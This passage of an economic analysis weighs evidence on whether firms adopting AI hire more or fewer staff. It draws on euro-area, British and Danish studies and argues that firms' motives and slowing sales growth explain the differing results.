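In the Information sector, where growth was clearest, there was no difference in any of the 11 earlier months, so faster growth beforehand is not a good explanation there. A new round of funding could still explain the result, because it would start the hiring and the AI spending at the same time without affecting the months before.

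The disagreement seems to depend more on why firms use AI than on how heavily they use it. The evidence on heavy use is mixed. Employment grew at the American firms that spent the most on AI, and heavy users in the euro area were more likely to hire, but British firms with bespoke AI systems were more likely to have cut staff than firms with only generic tools. Lebastard and Sondermann found that firms using AI for research and innovation drove the growth in employment, while those using it to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more. Only 15% of AI users gave labour costs as a reason.

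A later ECB blog post reports that firms at an early stage of adoption often use AI to cut costs and work more efficiently, while intensive users more often mention growth and innovation. A study of firms that spend heavily on AI will therefore include many that plan to expand, while a study that counts every firm with a chatbot or an automated workflow, as the Danish survey does, will include more that want to save money.

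Firms' motives do not fully explain the result for small firms in the euro area. Suppose a firm that would have had 20 employees falls 15% behind over three years, as the smaller Danish adopters did. It then has three fewer employees, a gap that grows by about one person a year. In a typical quarter, about 25 in every 100 such firms would fall one more person behind, and many would report a stable workforce instead of a growing one, or a shrinking one instead of a stable one. A survey of 5,300 firms should detect a difference that large if most of the small firms using AI had responded as the Danish ones did. Yet AI users as a whole were no less likely to be hiring.

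Many of these firms had probably used AI for less time than the Danish adopters. But unlike Bonin and colleagues, Lebastard and Sondermann also compared firms whose sales had changed in the same way. If the small Danish adopters hired less mainly because their sales growth had slowed, such a comparison would show no gap.

The productivity results support this. A small firm with 15% fewer staff and unchanged output would produce almost 18% more per worker. Aldasoro and colleagues found an average gain of only 4%, with most of the benefit going to medium and large firms. If small Danish firms are similar, their output must have fallen below its earlier path too. In that case, much of the 15% loss of staff would come from firms whose business was growing more slowly than before, though AI may still have replaced some of their office work, as the steeper fall in exposed occupations suggests.
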